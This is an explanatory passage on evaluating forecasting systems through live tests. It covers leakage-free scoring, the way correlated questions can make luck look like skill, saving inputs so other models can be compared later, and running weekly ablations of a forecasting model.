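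### Forecasting live

In a live test the outcome doesn't exist yet, so neither the system nor its developers can use it. Paleka and colleagues call live testing the gold standard. EMBERS met that standard by emailing alerts, which MITRE scored. A smaller team can send its forecasts to an outsider every Sunday. The team also has to forecast every week, including weeks when little happens, and record each change to the software, or the score will combine results from different versions of the system.

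Short live contests can mistake luck for skill when many of their questions depend on the same event. Suppose one court ruling will decide whether unions strike in 20 cities, and the chance of a strike is even. A forecaster who reports the true probability of 0.5 for each city scores 0.25. One who reports 0.95 for each city has an even chance of getting a better score, 0.0025, and one lucky guess will then look like 20 skilled forecasts. The remedy is to count the ruling as one event and wait for more such events before judging skill.

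Saving the inputs makes a live test more useful, because developers can later run other models on the same evidence. In the recordings by Tao and colleagues, the best of four models scored 0.217 just before the questions closed, while the market price scored 0.176 (lower is better). When the researchers examined the cases where the models trailed badly, they found that public information missed by the searches explained nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did.

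The Marenga team can run a live ablation with little extra work. It already keeps spare versions of its model that each leave out one source, so it can run them all every Sunday and store their forecasts beside the official one. Collecting 138 weekly comparisons takes more than two and a half years, which is a good reason to start before deciding which sources to keep.
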